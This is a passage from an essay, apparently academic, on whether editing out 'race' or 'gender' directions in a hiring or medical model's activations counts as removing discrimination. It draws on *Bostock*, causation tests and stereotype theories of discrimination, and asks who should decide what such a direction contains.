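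The Court also requires an employer to have intentionally treated someone differently because of sex, and an edit doesn't show what the employer intended. But the Court added that an employer who sets a rule that makes hiring depend on sex breaks the law even without knowing an applicant's sex. Whether using a biased model amounts to setting such a rule is a legal question, which measuring activations can't settle.

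The two sides in *Bostock* disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing a worker's sex, and the but-for test does not settle that. In *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, Krishnamurthi (2022) describes a rule he proposed with Mitchell Berman, which says that if changing one fact forces another to change, the facts that were probably among the employer's reasons should stay fixed. This rule would compare a gay man with a gay woman, and the workers in *Bostock* would have lost. Krishnamurthi supports the workers, and takes this result as a reason to doubt textualism, the Court's stated method of reading laws by the ordinary meaning of their words. He has separate objections to the but-for test, including that it fails to protect bisexual workers.

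The Berman–Krishnamurthi rule would probably have a similar effect if we applied it to a model. Suppose a model rejects Jamal because it infers from his name that he is poor. Poverty is then among the model's "reasons", so we would keep the inferred poverty fixed while changing his race, and find no racial discrimination. But someone who thinks the stereotype is the discrimination would want the inferred poverty to change along with his race.

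Krishnamurthi also worries that the but-for test could threaten affirmative action, because it applies to preferences in either direction. The same test would flag the preferences for Black candidates that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring models.

### Whether to neutralize a bundle

An employer may not care whether a direction represents race alone if removing it makes hiring fairer. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed several gaps between groups without first establishing everything their directions contained. An employer who waits for a perfect explanation may go on using a model that treats applicants unfairly.

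There is also a moral argument for removing the whole bundle. If a model penalizes Jamal by linking his name with poverty or crime, those links are part of the harm. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann count acting on such stereotypes as discrimination. On their view, an edit that removed only a racial label and kept the stereotypes would leave much of the wrong uncorrected.

The main argument against neutralizing a "race" direction is that the direction may also encode things that should affect the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need free transport to appointments. If the model's "race" direction also encodes poverty, neutralizing it could make poor patients of any race look less poor. The gap in predictions between Black and white patients would shrink, so the edit would look successful by that measure alone, but some patients who needed transport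 would lose it.

Some group differences are also legitimate. US constitutional law generally forbids the state from using sex as a proxy for other traits, but allows some classifications that track "real differences". The Virginia Military Institute, for example, may set different training requirements for women and men. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, a law article, proposes that courts ask why sex predicts the trait. If the likely reason is past injustice, they should presume that using sex is unlawful.

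This question is useful for each part of a bundle. Past injustice helps explain why race predicts income in the United States, which is a reason to stop a hiring model from treating a Black-sounding name as a sign of poverty. But the origin of a correlation can't settle every case. In the transport example, the link between race and poverty has the same history, but the hospital needs to know who is poor to help them.

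Neutralizing a bundle can also treat a stereotype as part of a group's definition. If a researcher computes a "gender" direction from sentences about gentle women and tough men, calling its removal "removing gender" treats gentleness as part of being a woman. The edit might also make the model give nurses of either sex less credit for being gentle with patients. Denton and colleagues avoided a similar problem by declining to compute a direction from the label "Male". For race, Sun and colleagues' results suggest a further risk, that a model may suppress some stereotypes only when it recognizes that race is involved.

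The case for neutralizing is strongest when nothing in the bundle should affect the decision, as when an employer screens IT résumés that already list the relevant skills. It is much weaker in medicine or social services, where parts of the bundle may be evidence of need. In either setting, someone should check who gains and loses, including people outside the groups being compared.

### Who decides what belongs to race

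At present, the person who assembles the contrast set usually decides which features count as part of race, often without presenting this as a decision. Mossé and colleagues want researchers to state their list of features so that others can challenge it on moral or factual grounds. Publishing the list before running the experiment would help. In the earlier imagined case, counting income as part of race changed the measured effect from one percentage point to seven, so a researcher who chose the features afterwards could pick the more convenient result.

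Courts may not supply a list, even for legal claims. In *Bostock*, the employers argued that "sex" meant only biological distinctions. The workers accepted this for the sake of argument, and the Court assumed it too, but said that its reasoning did not depend on the definition. The Court still had to choose which other facts about the workers to hold fixed.

Developers know which edits are technically possible, but they and the employers who use the models have an interest in reporting small gaps. The people affected by a model's outputs often know what a name or a way of speaking conveys, and a bad choice harms them, though they may disagree with one another. It seems best for researchers to measure the parts of a bundle separately, for whoever is accountable for the decision to choose among them, and for the people affected to be able to contest that choice. An employer and a hospital could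 then start from the same measurements and remove different parts of the direction.
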